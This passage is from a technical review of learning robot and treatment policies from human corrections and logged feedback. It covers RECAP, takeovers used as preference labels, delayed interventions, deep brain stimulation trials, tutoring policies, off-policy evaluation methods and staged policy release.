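In another experiment, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often got the collar wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text presents this as learning without any corrections, but an appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. Until that discrepancy is resolved, the result is stronger evidence that RECAP can remove a specific mistake than that it can do so without corrections.

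Physical Intelligence also had one robot make espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and another fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Robots also assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory. The paper doesn't report how many failures occurred during these runs.

People still had to label the attempts, intervene and reset the scene. The robot also explored little. It mostly repeated the actions that already seemed best and found new ones only through chance variation and human corrections.

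### Learning during deployment

Training in rounds delays each improvement until a full round of data collection and training is finished. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots while the robots worked. The robots sent each finished attempt to a central computer, which mixed it with older data and sent back an updated policy every 50 training steps. Only the first stage of training, which uses a fixed log, is strictly offline.

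Their method learns a Q-function instead of the value of past behavior. To value the next state, it uses a percentile of the estimated values of the actions in the log, rather than the maximum. The percentile is lower when those values are more spread out, which makes the method mildly pessimistic. In the offline stage the percentile averaged 52, barely above the median, so the learned values correspond to decisions only slightly better than those in the log.

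The team tested four grocery-shelf tasks and four longer tasks, such as brewing tea and packing shoes. They scored the grocery tasks by success rate and the longer tasks with partial credit for each stage. HG-DAgger is a standard method in which people take over when they see fit and the policy imitates what they do. In this version, the policy trained on successful attempts from the deployment.

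| Method | Grocery tasks | Longer tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP, the team's version | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| New method, offline stage only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| New method, with learning during deployment | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Most of the improvement over RECAP on the longer tasks came during deployment, which lasted four hours and produced about 60 hours of robot data. Before deployment, the new method did worse than RECAP at making tea and fruit juice, so a Q-function alone doesn't explain the improvement.

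The team had adapted RECAP to train one policy for all eight tasks, whereas Physical Intelligence trained specialists, so the comparison doesn't show which original system is better. *RePO-VLA* (2026) also used another group's reproduction of RECAP, because no official code was available when the paper was submitted. It compared the methods using equal amounts of recovery data collected in different ways, and cautions that the result doesn't prove either method superior.

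Corrections are harder to provide for a larger fleet because each correction needs a person's full attention. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, operators only label outcomes and reset the scene. All the actions used for further learning come from the robots.

### Takeovers as preferences

A correction also shows what the person didn't want. *OHP-RL* (2026) pairs the person's action with the action the policy proposed at the same moment, and stores the first as preferred and the second as rejected. This turns a takeover into a preference label without asking the person to compare anything.

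*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2026) does this with short movements. The operator wears a headset that draws the robot's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds in the real workspace, and can take over before a mistake happens. During the takeover, the policy keeps proposing movements, which the robot doesn't carry out. Each proposal becomes the rejected half of a pair, and the robot's actual movement over the next 1.5 seconds becomes the preferred half. The method leaves out the last proposal before the operator lets go, because letting go suggests that the proposal was acceptable.

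Write ℓ for the policy's imitation loss on a movement, which is low if the policy would readily produce it. The modeled chance that the person prefers the correction is

1 / [1 + exp(−β(ℓ(rejected) − ℓ(correction)))]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a lower imitation loss in place of a higher reward. Training raises the probability given by this formula while the policy continues to imitate the original demonstrations.

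With only five episodes of corrections per condition, the method, PHIL, raised average success on real robots from 44.0% with HG-DAgger to 70.3% for one type of policy, and from 57.8% to 76.9% for a vision-language-action model. But PHIL used early corrections made with the headset, while HG-DAgger used ordinary ones made by watching the robot. A further experiment separated the two changes. The table averages its results over four tasks, with 25 attempts at each:

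| Training method | Ordinary corrections | Mixture | Early corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 37% | 52% | 40% |
| PHIL | 31% | 12% | 54% |

PHIL, the preference method, had an advantage over imitation only with early corrections. With ordinary corrections it did slightly worse than imitation. With a mixture of the two it nearly stopped working, while imitation on the same mixture did almost as well as PHIL at its best. It is unclear why PHIL did so badly on the mixture, but a company would have this kind of data if its operators sometimes reacted early and sometimes late.

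Ordinary corrections caused another problem. They often begin after a mistake, so they include recovery movements, such as backing away and trying again. Policies trained on them made these movements when nothing had gone wrong about ten times as often as policies trained on early corrections. RECAP would also label these movements positive. That label is reasonable just after a mistake, but the policy has to learn when the movements apply.

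### Late takeovers blame the wrong action

Some methods also treat the moments just before a takeover as bad. That works if people react at once. But if a car drifts off the road and the supervisor takes over just before it hits a tree, the method marks the last second of driving as bad and misses the much earlier mistake. The car then learns to avoid trees rather than to stay on the road.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) measured the effect of delayed interventions on a simulated humanoid. Policies trained with HG-DAgger on equal amounts of expert data earned an average reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays. An automatic expert decided when to take over, so the experiment separates the effect of delay from other human errors.

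In simulated driving, where human supervisors did take over, they were sometimes late without being told to delay. They were slow to notice some errors, and sometimes they waited to see whether the car would recover. Zhu and colleagues expect such delays to grow as a policy improves and people come to trust it.

In their remedy, the person rates afterward how much had gone wrong before each takeover, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash that was already unavoidable. The method then compares stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover at level 3 must have contained more error than one that a supervisor watching at level 3 or stricter let pass. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these comparisons estimates how bad each action was, so the method can attribute a takeover to an early mistake instead of the last few moments before it.

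On a simulated highway, 34% of drives with this method ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% with HG-DAgger. The rate was 100% with a method that penalized the moments just before each takeover. The gains were smaller at a roundabout (24% against 36%) and an intersection (40% against 45%). When rough labels replaced the supervisors' own ratings, this method's failure rate on the highway rose to 58%.

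### Does a takeover mean disapproval?

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested what can be learned from takeovers by recording eight people, all familiar with remote control, as they supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The researchers also trained a strong reference policy for each task to estimate the value of every action by the robot or the person.

The robot's action at the moment of a takeover was hardly worse than its actions at other times. People took over when progress had stalled for a while, because they were dissatisfied with the robot's recent behavior more than with any particular action. A rule based on recent progress predicted takeovers better than one based on the quality of the current action, but only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted happened, which leaves much of the decision to intervene unexplained.

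The corrections were also less expert than RECAP assumes. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up farther from success than when the person took control. By the reference policy's estimates, an action during a takeover left the robot about three times as far from finishing as the best action would have. An action in an ordinary demonstration left it about twice as far.

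These figures may understate how well people perform. The participants steered a simulated arm with a desktop controller and saw it only through two camera views, while Physical Intelligence used expert operators on real robots. A person may also have been following a different plan, such as gripping an object from the other side, which would count as inefficient when measured against a reference policy that learned only one way. Different plans are still a problem for training, though, because a policy that imitates both may switch between them.

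Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest treating a correction as a hint about what to try. Their method gives the robot a small bonus for actions like the person's, and the bonus matters less as takeovers become rare. The bonus has to be kept out of the values of earlier states, because ordinary bootstrapping would spread it back to the mistakes that caused the takeover, and the robot would learn to make them. On a real two-armed robot putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, the method succeeded in 50% of 30 attempts. A method that imitated the corrections alongside reinforcement learning never completed the task. Both learned during live practice, so the result doesn't show how well the bonus would work with a fixed log.

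People also differ in when they object. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people and note that people's decisions to intervene don't always match whether the robot is succeeding. They assume only that a correction is better than what the robot was about to do, not that it is the best behavior. Comparing the correction with the robot's plan was most useful for working out the person's goal, while comparing the moments before the takeover with each other was better for predicting when someone would step in.

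Some corrections reflect a user's taste rather than an error by the robot. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) simulates users who want a delivery robot to take different routes around a wall. One user prefers the low gap and another the high gap. Both routes work, but each user takes over when the robot heads for the gap they don't prefer. Another user wants the object just outside the target area, so a robot that follows this user fails the task. Under RECAP, the failed outcome would lower the values in that user's episodes, but the corrections would still carry a positive label.

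## Brain stimulation and tutoring: judging a policy before people are exposed to it

Physical Intelligence could test a new policy by running it a few hundred times, because mistakes in folding shirts harm nobody. A policy that controls a stimulator in a patient's brain, or decides what help a student gets, needs some evidence in its favor before anyone tries it. Off-policy evaluation aims to provide this evidence by estimating from old logs how a new policy would perform.

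### Four patients with Parkinson's disease

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from electrodes in the basal ganglia, brain structures that help control movement. When Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) wrote *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, approved devices in the United States used a fixed pulse strength. Constant stimulation drains the battery and can impair speech or cause involuntary movements. The researchers instead trained policies that adjust the strength every two seconds.

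Parkinson's disease can raise beta amplitude, the strength of brain waves at roughly 13 to 35 hertz. The state was the last ten readings of beta amplitude, and the action was the stimulation strength, as a fraction of the level the patient's clinicians had chosen. The reward at each step was −0.3 times that fraction, minus 1 if beta amplitude was above a threshold. Stimulating at 60% therefore gave a reward of −0.18 when beta amplitude was low and −1.18 when it was high.

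Human feedback came only at the end of each session, which lasted 5 to 20 minutes. The patient rated the treatment from 1 to 10 and did a ten-second test of opening and closing one hand, and a watch measured tremor. The team used these results to evaluate policies but left them out of the training reward.

The log began with data from a controller that chose stimulation strengths at random above a safety floor, and it grew as learned policies ran. In the group's later description of the experiments, the floor was 40% for one patient and 60% for the other three. Patients visited monthly and tried two to four policies in a day under close supervision, with a session of constant stimulation between policies. Between visits, the team retrained on each patient's log and forecast which policies were worth testing next.

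The learned policies used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy than constant stimulation, a significant reduction for all four patients. Most comparisons of symptoms, ratings and beta amplitude showed no significant difference. Gao, Feng and colleagues conclude that the treatment worked about as well, but the sessions were so few and short that a moderate loss of benefit could easily have gone undetected. A large loss would probably have been detected, because most of the same measures changed significantly when the stimulation was off.

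### Why training results are not a forecast

A low training loss shows that a network fits the logged data, but it is weak evidence about actions outside the log. The policy's own Q-values and any learned reward are no better for predicting how the policy will perform, because training pushes the policy toward actions they overrate.

Even a hand-programmed reward can rank policies badly. Gao, Gao and colleagues show this for the stimulation patients in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (2023). They tested six policies per patient for more than 100 minutes each and calculated a human return, in which the patient's rating counted for 50% and the hand and tremor measurements for 25% each. The programmed return correlated negatively with the human return for all four patients, with correlations from −0.28 to −0.60.

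The correlations are negative because policies with better programmed returns tended to have worse human returns. The paper attributes the minus signs to the programmed rewards all being penalties and the human returns all being positive, but that can't be the reason, since adding a constant to either set of numbers leaves a correlation unchanged. For one patient, the policy with the second-best programmed return had a human return a third lower than any other policy's. A policy can avoid much of the programmed penalty just by stimulating weakly.

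### Importance sampling

The most direct forecast reuses logged outcomes but gives more weight to sessions that the new policy would have been likely to produce. This is importance sampling. If β is the behavior policy and π the new one, the weight of a session is

w = [π(a₀|s₀)/β(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁)] × … over all its steps

and the forecast is the average of w × return over the log. If the behavior policy is known and sometimes takes every action that the new policy might take, the forecast is right on average. A single forecast can still be far off.

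Suppose a session has ten decisions between low and high stimulation. The old controller flipped a coin each time, and the new policy chooses low 90% of the time. Every low choice in the log then multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and every high choice multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Here are five logged sessions:

| Low choices out of 10 | Patient's rating | Weight | Share of total weight |
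|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.0007 | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 8 | 0.006 | 0.02% |
| 6 | 7 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 8 | 0.49 | 1.2% |
| 9 | 3 | 39.7 | 98.6% |

The forecast is 24.7, on a scale that ends at 10. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions, which gives 3.1. That is within the scale, but it depends almost entirely on the last patient's rating.

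The effective sample size measures this problem:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1.03, whereas it would equal the number of sessions if all weights were equal. Longer sessions make this problem worse. A stimulation session in the human-feedback study had at least 300 steps. If a new policy is 5% more likely than the old one to take each recorded action, the weight after 300 steps is about 2.3 million.

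Medical logs have the same problem. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) points out that if the new policy always picks the same treatment in a given state, any patient who received a different treatment at any step gets a weight of zero. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) evaluated several policies on 500 patient histories. For one policy, a single history had more than 99.9% of the total weight. The study's main method had an effective sample size of 1.9, and even a model fitted to doctors' own decisions had only 2.46.

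A larger log does not necessarily help. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, 44,894 patients gave an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21% of the total. The study cites 10% as a common minimum for a reliable forecast.

### Forecasts from models

A second approach fits a model to the log. The model can be a simulator that predicts the next state and reward, and the new policy is then run in it. It can also be a Q-function for the new policy, fitted by a method called fitted Q evaluation. The update resembles Q-learning, but the target uses the action the new policy would take next instead of the highest-valued one. Models avoid enormous weights, but they can be wrong wherever the log has poor coverage.

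Doubly robust estimates combine the two approaches. For a single decision,

estimate = model's forecast + average of w × (actual reward − predicted reward)

If the model predicts a rating of 7 but the logged ratings, after weighting, average 1 point below its predictions, the estimate is 6. When the model is accurate, the weights multiply only small errors. As data accumulate, the estimate approaches the true value if either the model or the weights are correct, but both may be wrong.

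Because the methods fail in different ways, *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four kinds of estimate. Agreement between them is reassuring, but none can correct for information missing from the log. If doctors gave a stronger drug to patients who looked worse, and nobody recorded how the patients looked, the drug may look harmful under every method. The choice of method can also affect the result. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) cites a reanalysis that found an early sepsis policy's apparent advantage over doctors came partly from the evaluation procedure.

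### One rating for three hundred decisions

Human feedback is harder to forecast than a programmed reward. A program can calculate its reward every two seconds, but a patient gives one rating at the end. That rating may depend on medication, the day's activity, symptoms and personal taste, most of which the brain readings don't show. Patients often can't make comparisons either, since they can't have the same operation twice.

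Late feedback also removes the benefit of per-decision importance sampling, which weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step. When the only reward comes at the end, its weight is the product of all the ratios.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* therefore tries to reconstruct a human reward for every step. The method has three stages:

1. A neural network learns to summarize each moment of a session as a short list of numbers. From these summaries it has to reproduce the states, the programmed rewards and the final human return.
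2. A second network assigns a human reward to each step. The discounted sum of these rewards should equal the return that the person actually gave, and moments with similar summaries should get similar rewards.
3. The reconstructed rewards replace the programmed ones in the log, and any standard estimator can use them.

For the similarity rule, the method finds the logged moments nearest to a given moment and pulls that moment's reward toward (1 − γ) times the human return of each neighbor's session. A constant reward of that size would add up to the same return over a long session. With γ = 0.9, if a moment's neighbors come from sessions with returns of 9 and 5, the method pulls its reward toward 0.9 and 0.5.

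The researchers prove that knowing the per-step rewards cannot increase the variance of importance sampling, under two assumptions about the rewards and weights. But the proof concerns the true per-step rewards, and many different sequences of rewards add up to the same rating. The reconstruction is a way to share information between sessions, and nobody can check whether a patient was more comfortable at the steps where it assigns higher rewards.

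### Testing the forecasts on patients and students

The patient data were logged under random control, a conventional controller tuned by clinicians and engineers, and early learned policies. Most of the early policies achieved at most 60% of the return of the policies whose performance was to be forecast.

The second experiment used a tutoring program in an introductory probability and statistics course at North Carolina State University. Over five years, 1,288 students took part. For each of 12 problems, the program had the student work alone, work with hints or study the full solution. The program earned 1 point if the student's answer was at least 80% correct and no points if it showed the solution.

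The human return compared exams before and after the problems:

(score after − score before) / √(1 − score before)

A student who went from 36% to 68% would get a gain of 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. The correlation between this gain and the programmed reward never exceeded 0.19 in any year. The log covered 1,148 students from the first four years. In the fifth year, another 140 students each used one of four policies, three learned and one random, and the researchers tried to forecast the results.

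They compared their method with two simple ways of filling in the missing rewards. Rescale puts the entire human return on the last step. Fusion uses the programmed reward at each step and puts the remaining difference from the human return on the last. The table shows the change from rescale to the reconstructed rewards, with results averaged over the four patients. Error is the average gap between the forecast and the measured return. A rank correlation of 1 means the forecasts put the policies in the right order. DICE estimates how often the new policy would visit each situation compared with the log, which avoids multiplying ratios over a whole session.

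| Estimator | Patients: error | Patients: rank correlation | Students: error | Students: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.66 → 0.29 | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.40 → 0.80 |
| Doubly robust | 1.12 → 0.21 | 0.56 → 0.73 | 1.03 → 0.86 | 0.40 → 0.53 |
| DICE | 2.28 → 0.89 | 0.50 → 0.76 | 2.33 → 1.01 | 0.33 → 0.53 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.76 → 0.34 | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.98 → 0.59 | 0.40 → 0.47 |

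The method reduced errors and improved rankings for every estimator in both experiments. But someone releasing a policy mostly needs to choose the best one, and the method helped little with that. Regret measures this as the share of the best policy's return lost by choosing the policy with the highest forecast. For the patients, regret was about 4% to 6% with or without reconstruction. Clinicians had already screened out weak policies, so most of the remaining ones had similar returns.

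For the students, the regret was 36% to 45% with rescale and 37% to 41% with reconstruction. Importance sampling had a regret of 41% despite a rank correlation of 0.80. With four policies, swapping two neighbors in an otherwise correct order gives 0.80, so a ranking can score this well with the wrong policy at the top. In both experiments, using the first-stage network alone to predict the human return gave the lowest average regret, although its errors were large. For the students, that advantage was within the margin of error.

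The true order of the tutoring policies is also uncertain, since each had only about 35 students if the groups were equal in size. Because clinicians required at least moderate effectiveness before full testing, the patient experiment does not show whether the method would detect a harmful policy.

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) uses people's past rankings of answers to estimate how well another language model would do, without a new human study. This kind of feedback is easier to forecast because each ranked list is a single decision, so the weights don't multiply over hundreds of steps.

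Other stimulation researchers propose doing more of the learning in the patient. *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) trains a policy on a computer model of the brain using only signals that a device could measure in a patient, so that training could continue after implantation. Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, skip prior training and tune the frequency and strength of the pulses directly, though so far only on a computer model. Either approach would make a forecast less reliable, because the policy would keep changing after its review.

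### Choosing among candidates with a few live trials

Offline training usually produces many candidate policies, since researchers vary the algorithm, its settings and the length of training. The simplest way to choose without live trials is to forecast each policy's return and pick the policy with the highest forecast. The highest of many noisy forecasts is usually too high, as with the barely tried actions in the greenhouse.

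A few live trials can correct such mistakes. In *Active Offline Policy Selection*, Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021) treat each offline forecast and each live trial as a noisy measurement of a policy's value. They assume that policies that act alike have similar values, so a trial of one policy also changes the estimates for similar policies. They measure similarity by comparing the actions that two policies would take in states from the log, which requires no new trials.

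The next policy to try is the one with the highest

estimated value + √(k × remaining variance)

where k sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose k is 1, one policy has an estimate of 7 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has 6.5 with a standard deviation of 2. Their scores are 7.5 and 8.5, so the second gets the trial. After the last trial, the method recommends the policy with the highest estimated value, without the bonus for uncertainty.

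In simulated robot manipulation with 200 candidates, this cut the regret of the offline forecast by more than half within 100 trials. Testing all the candidates equally often, without using the forecasts, did worse than relying on the forecasts alone. Starting from very poor forecasts could be worse than starting from none.

The researchers also used 36 policies for a real robot that stacks objects. Fitted Q evaluation already ranked these well, and the active method needed somewhat fewer than 200 evaluations to improve on it. In each evaluation, the robot made one attempt with each of five sets of objects. That many evaluations may be practical for a robot, but at four policies per monthly visit, 200 evaluations in one patient would take more than four years.

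The rule is also the opposite of pessimism, because it favors policies whose values are uncertain. Konyushkova and colleagues assume that a separate safety controller stops dangerous behavior, and suggest adding safety constraints to the search. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses its limited live interaction for further training as well as testing. It forecasts how much each candidate would improve and trains the most promising one next.

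### When a student model is too optimistic

In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) used four logs of online learning, the largest with 100,000 students, to learn policies for choosing the difficulty of exercises. They treat each exercise as a separate decision, so importance weights don't multiply over a student's whole history, but the policy doesn't account for the effect of one exercise on the next.

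They describe students and exercises with the Rasch model, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(correct) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(proficiency − difficulty))]

The reward for a correct answer is the exercise's difficulty minus that of the easiest exercise, and the reward for a wrong answer is zero. The policy should therefore choose hard exercises that the student can still answer correctly.

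On three of the logs, the best learned policies had forecasts 22% to 39% above the logged policy's, and they scored higher under several estimators. On the fourth log, from the ASSISTments platform in 2009, the Rasch model could mislead because its predictions were off by 0.11 on the researchers' measure of calibration, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 on the other logs. A model is well calibrated if, for example, students succeed about 70% of the time when it predicts a 70% chance of success.

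The researchers calculated the policy that would be best if the Rasch model were true. On the 2009 log, the model predicted a reward of 0.79 for this policy and 0.65 for the logged policy, a gain of 21% from harder exercises. Weighted importance sampling, which uses students' actual answers, estimated rewards of 0.54 and 0.64, a loss of 16%. Girard and colleagues recommend reporting calibration with any such model forecast.

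A good forecast here still would not show that students learn more, because the reward measures only success on hard exercises. The reward also depends on where the difficulty scale starts. For the same average student under the Rasch model, the best exercise has about a 40% chance of success on the 2009 log but about a 73% chance on the largest log, which includes much easier exercises. The forecasts also use a proficiency estimate from each student's complete record, which a tutor would not have for a new student.

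### A few vetted policies for many users

Reviewing a policy takes work, so the number of policies matters too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of medical powered leg exoskeletons, for which US rules require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Repeating this for each user's policy would be impractical, but a single policy for everyone may suit some people badly.

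PREC serves many users with a few policies. Each user labels some recorded movements good or bad. PREC maintains several reward models and assigns each user to the one that best explains their labels. It then retrains each model mainly on labels from its own group, and repeats both steps. Labels from outside the group keep a small weight, which prevents a model with few users from overfitting to those users. Finally, PREC uses each reward model to train one policy offline.

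In tests with 30 simulated users and four simulated robots, sets of three or five policies gave higher satisfaction than one shared policy, both on average and among the least satisfied 30% of users. The sets also did better than a separate policy for each user, because 50 or 100 labels were too few to learn one person's reward reliably. The ranking mostly held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

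Reviewing five policies instead of 30 would save a lot of work, but the study didn't include a review. Scripts generated all the labels from three known features of movement, and real people's preferences may not fall into such clear groups. A reviewer would also have to consider what happens when a user gets a policy meant for another group.

### Releasing a policy in stages

When a forecast is uncertain, a developer can expose a few people to the policy first and expand only if the results are good. Early stages can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If nothing goes wrong in n independent sessions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), or 10% after 30 sessions and 0.1% after 3,000. Repeated sessions with the same four patients provide less assurance than independent ones. Staging also helps only with problems that somebody measures and is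 willing to act on, as the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed.

Changing the policy in stages also makes the forecasts more reliable. In the example with ten decisions, going directly from 50% low stimulation to 90% leaves an effective sample size of about 0.7% of a large log, while going from 50% to 60% leaves about 68%. If the developer then moves to 70%, 80% and 90%, collecting a new log at each stage, the effective sample size for every forecast stays above half of the log used. The patients are never far from a policy that has already been tried, and the developer can stop at 70% if the ratings fall. On the Duke trial's monthly schedule, this would take about four months.
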